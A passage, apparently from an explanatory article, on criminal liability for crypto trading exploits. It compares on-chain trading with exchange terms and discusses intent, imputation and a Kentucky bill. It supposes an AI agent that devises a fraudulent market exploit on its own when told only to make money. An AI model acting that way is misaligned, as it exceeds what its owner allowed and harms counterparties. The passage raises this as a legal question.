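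A trader benefits from the absence of terms only on-chain. The DeFi Education Fund, which supported the brothers, contrasted Ethereum with regulated exchanges, where courts have upheld fraud cases against traders who placed orders they secretly meant to cancel. Those traders had agreed to rules against doing so. An agent using an exchange account also trades under terms that the account holder has accepted, so the account comes with obligations that a wallet doesn't have.

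If an AI agent devised a similar exploit on its own, prosecutors would have to decide whom to charge. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, which could be hard to prove against an owner who had only told the agent to make money. Gervais and Nay argue that courts already infer and impute intent in many areas of law, and could do the same here without deciding whether an AI has a mind. A Kentucky bill described in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) may address part of the problem by confirming that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability.
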